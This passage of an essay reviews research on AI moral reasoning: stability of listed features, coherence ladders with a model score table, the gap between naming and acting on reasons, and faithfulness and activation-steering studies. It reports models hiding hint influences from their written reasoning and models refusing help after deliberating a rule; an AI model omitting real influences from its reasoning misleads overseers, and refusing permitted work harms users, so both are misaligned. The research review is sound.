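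The noise often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this was mostly because the model divided the same content more or less finely, but they admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect some real changes. The measure finds the closest match for each feature and averages the scores. Suppose a model lists eight features of Ethan's visit and the noise makes it omit only the thin children. If the other seven features still score 0.86 and the missing one scores 0.60, the average is about 0.83, well above the floor, even though the model has omitted the most important fact.

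The study measures something like the stability rate, but for lists of features rather than decisions. It does not measure the response rate, because none of the changes was meant to be morally relevant. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that always wrote "consider everyone's wellbeing and rights" would be perfectly stable without detecting anything about the case. They rely on earlier comparisons with humans to show that models can identify the right features in clean cases.

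### Whether a model's preferences fit together

If a reason for an option gets stronger and nothing else changes, a model that responds to reasons should not become less likely to choose that option. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders", each made up of seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. An invented example is a ladder that runs from a wetland losing nearly all its birds to one where every species recovers. The model chooses 20 times between each version and an unrelated statement, such as one about a city opening a new library.

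The main score is the percentage of these comparisons in which the model's preference for the wetland never falls as the wetland improves, so a higher score means more coherent preferences. If the model chooses the wetland ten times out of 20 at the fourth step and nine times at the fifth, the whole comparison counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues used 100 ladders and 30 unrelated statements, which gives 3,000 comparisons for each model. Across 16 models and settings, scores averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The table shows the models they tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

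| Model | Coherence without reasoning | Coherence with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved every model in the table except GLM-4.5. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the medium-sized one in both settings, which counts against an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge as models grow. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So they could tell which wetland was better off, but did not always weigh the improvement properly against the library. Coherence was lowest on personal freedom and religion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements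 in their training texts.

Under this score, a single small dip in preference is enough for failure, although most models' preferences rose overall. Yet a model that chose the library every time, however well the wetland did, would pass. This leniency may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest coherence score but the smallest share of comparisons (58%) with a statistically reliable upward trend. Its preferences may have stayed level for good reasons, since some statements matter far more than others. But a model could also score highly by ignoring the change, much as the courier firm's rigid model gets a perfect stability rate by never breaking a promise.

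*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) also examines consistency and concludes that models must be able to reproduce their own moral reasoning before anyone can usefully give them values from outside. Perfect consistency seems too much to ask, because people's preferences are not perfectly ordered either. Ajayi and colleagues checked their ladders with another language model and did not give the full task to people, so we cannot tell from their results whether 60% is worse than most people would do.

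### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

A pessimist can argue that these systems do well when a test points out what matters and worse when it does not, that their answers omit much of what philosophers look for, and that their preferences are inconsistent. An optimist can reply that the same models mention most of those considerations when asked for them, and that irrelevant noise hardly changes the features they list. The optimist can add that the early results on noisy cases came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the encouraging ones came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the disagreement may reflect progress.

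Lazar is an author of studies on both sides. *Discerning What Matters* and the study of coherence support the pessimist, and the later papers on rubrics and noise support the optimist. His group deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own earlier conclusions. But when Lazar writes about how good frontier models are at ethics, he is partly reporting his own group's work, so results from other groups using the same methods would be valuable.

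Current models seem to have the relevant moral knowledge, since they can name most of the considerations that bear on a case when someone describes it and asks for a list. It is more doubtful whether those considerations control what the models decide. According to Zhu and Lazar, an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous. Kilov and colleagues (2026) used the same emotional stories and found that the considerations models listed stayed largely the same. The two experiments used different cases, but their results are compatible, because a model might list the same considerations before and after reading a sad story and still reach a different verdict.

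### Knowing a reason and acting on it

Aleks showed the same gap between listing and deciding, and could tick "risk to others" for a path on a safety form and then choose the path by its length. None of the studies by Lazar's group described above puts a model in Aleks's position. The models write lists, mark schemes and analyses, or choose between statements, but none of this affects a bystander. Kilov and colleagues say that their 2026 study concerns the ability to reason about cases in a text, and that its findings cannot be generalised to competence in practice.

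In a related criticism, *Position* (2026) argues that tests have concentrated on what models value and neglected whether they can work out what those values require in a particular situation. For example, a model may value privacy and still not know whether a school nurse should tell a parent about a pupil's injury. MINT Lab describes older evidence of this problem. In a 2024 study, the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed on one questionnaire explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

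A model may identify what its values require and still do something else. In the experiment on blind refusal, models often discussed whether a rule deserved obedience and then refused to help anyway. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a written test mainly measures receptivity. Someone could test reactivity by giving a model control of the courier firm's simulated van and putting news of the flood among the day's other messages, without telling the model that the task involves ethics. The testers would calculate the two rates from where the van went and ignore what the model wrote.

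Kilov and colleagues still expect skill at reasoning about written cases to help, because developers might be able to build on it when training models to use better judgement in practice. This is plausible, since a system cannot respond to a reason it doesn't detect. But developers would need evidence that the training had improved the model's judgement in practice, and better essays from the model about written cases would not provide it.

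### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A model's explanation of a decision may not describe what led to that decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. A false explanation is not necessarily a lie, since people who choose a jar of jam because of its position on the shelf may sincerely say they chose it for its colour.

Comparing two versions of a question can also test faithfulness, meaning whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote beforehand mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the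 time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These were not moral questions, and newer models may behave differently. But if models also omit such influences in moral cases, one could recommend evicting a tenant because the user sounded confident, while its written reasoning discussed only fairness to the landlord.

MINT Lab reports that Samway and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, but another person will die as a result. The models relied more on duties and rights when they reasoned before answering, and more on consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. MINT Lab takes this to show that models adapt their justifications to the task and have no stable ethical framework.

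The result is suspicious, but it does not show that either set of reasons was false. A model that reasons first may reach its answer by a different process than one that answers immediately, and each explanation could be accurate for its own process. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, these might be two mechanisms, as deliberation and habit are in people. Testing whether the explanations are faithful would require changing the duties in a case while keeping the consequences the same, then checking whether the answers changed as the explanations implied.

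Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They averaged a model's activity over scenarios about care and subtracted its average over other scenarios, which left a pattern associated with care in particular. They found patterns for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in the same way. When they strengthened or weakened a pattern while a model was answering, the model's moral outputs shifted in predictable ways.

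This is better evidence than a model's own explanation, because it shows that something connected with care can affect the answer whatever the model writes about it. But it falls well short of showing that a model acts for moral reasons. Yu and colleagues changed the patterns artificially, so the experiment does not show which pattern decided the answer in an ordinary case. The pattern for care might also respond mostly to words like "suffering" and "child", and miss the thin children in the house that Ethan visited, where nobody mentions suffering. A more demanding experiment would use pairs of cases that differ only in an injury to a bystander, and suppress the pattern for care in both. If the model then stopped responding to the injury but still responded to other relevant changes, that would be good reason to think the injury had been affecting its decisions as a matter of care.
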